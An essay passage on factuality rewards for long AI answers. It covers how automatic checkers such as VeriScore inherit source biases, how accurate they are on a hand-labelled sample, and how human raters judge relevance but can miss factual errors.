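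Automatic checkers also inherit the biases of their sources. When the reproducibility study checked the same biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points for the methods that gave long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results supported. In the hand-labelled sample, where both researchers agreed on a label, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on VeriScore's labels would learn to avoid true claims that are hard to find online, and might repeat a legend that appears on many websites.

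The two positions are closer than they look, because a factuality reward for long answers also depends on someone's preferences. Without a judgement of relevance, it rewards accurate facts about garden design even when the question is about something else. Someone also has to decide how much detail a reader wants, and how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. Raters are well placed to make most of these decisions, which don't require knowing whether cracking your knuckles leads to arthritis. But some do depend on the facts. Clear, friendly and relevant instructions for taking the wrong medicine aren't useful, but a rater who doesn't know the medicine is wrong will still mark them as useful.
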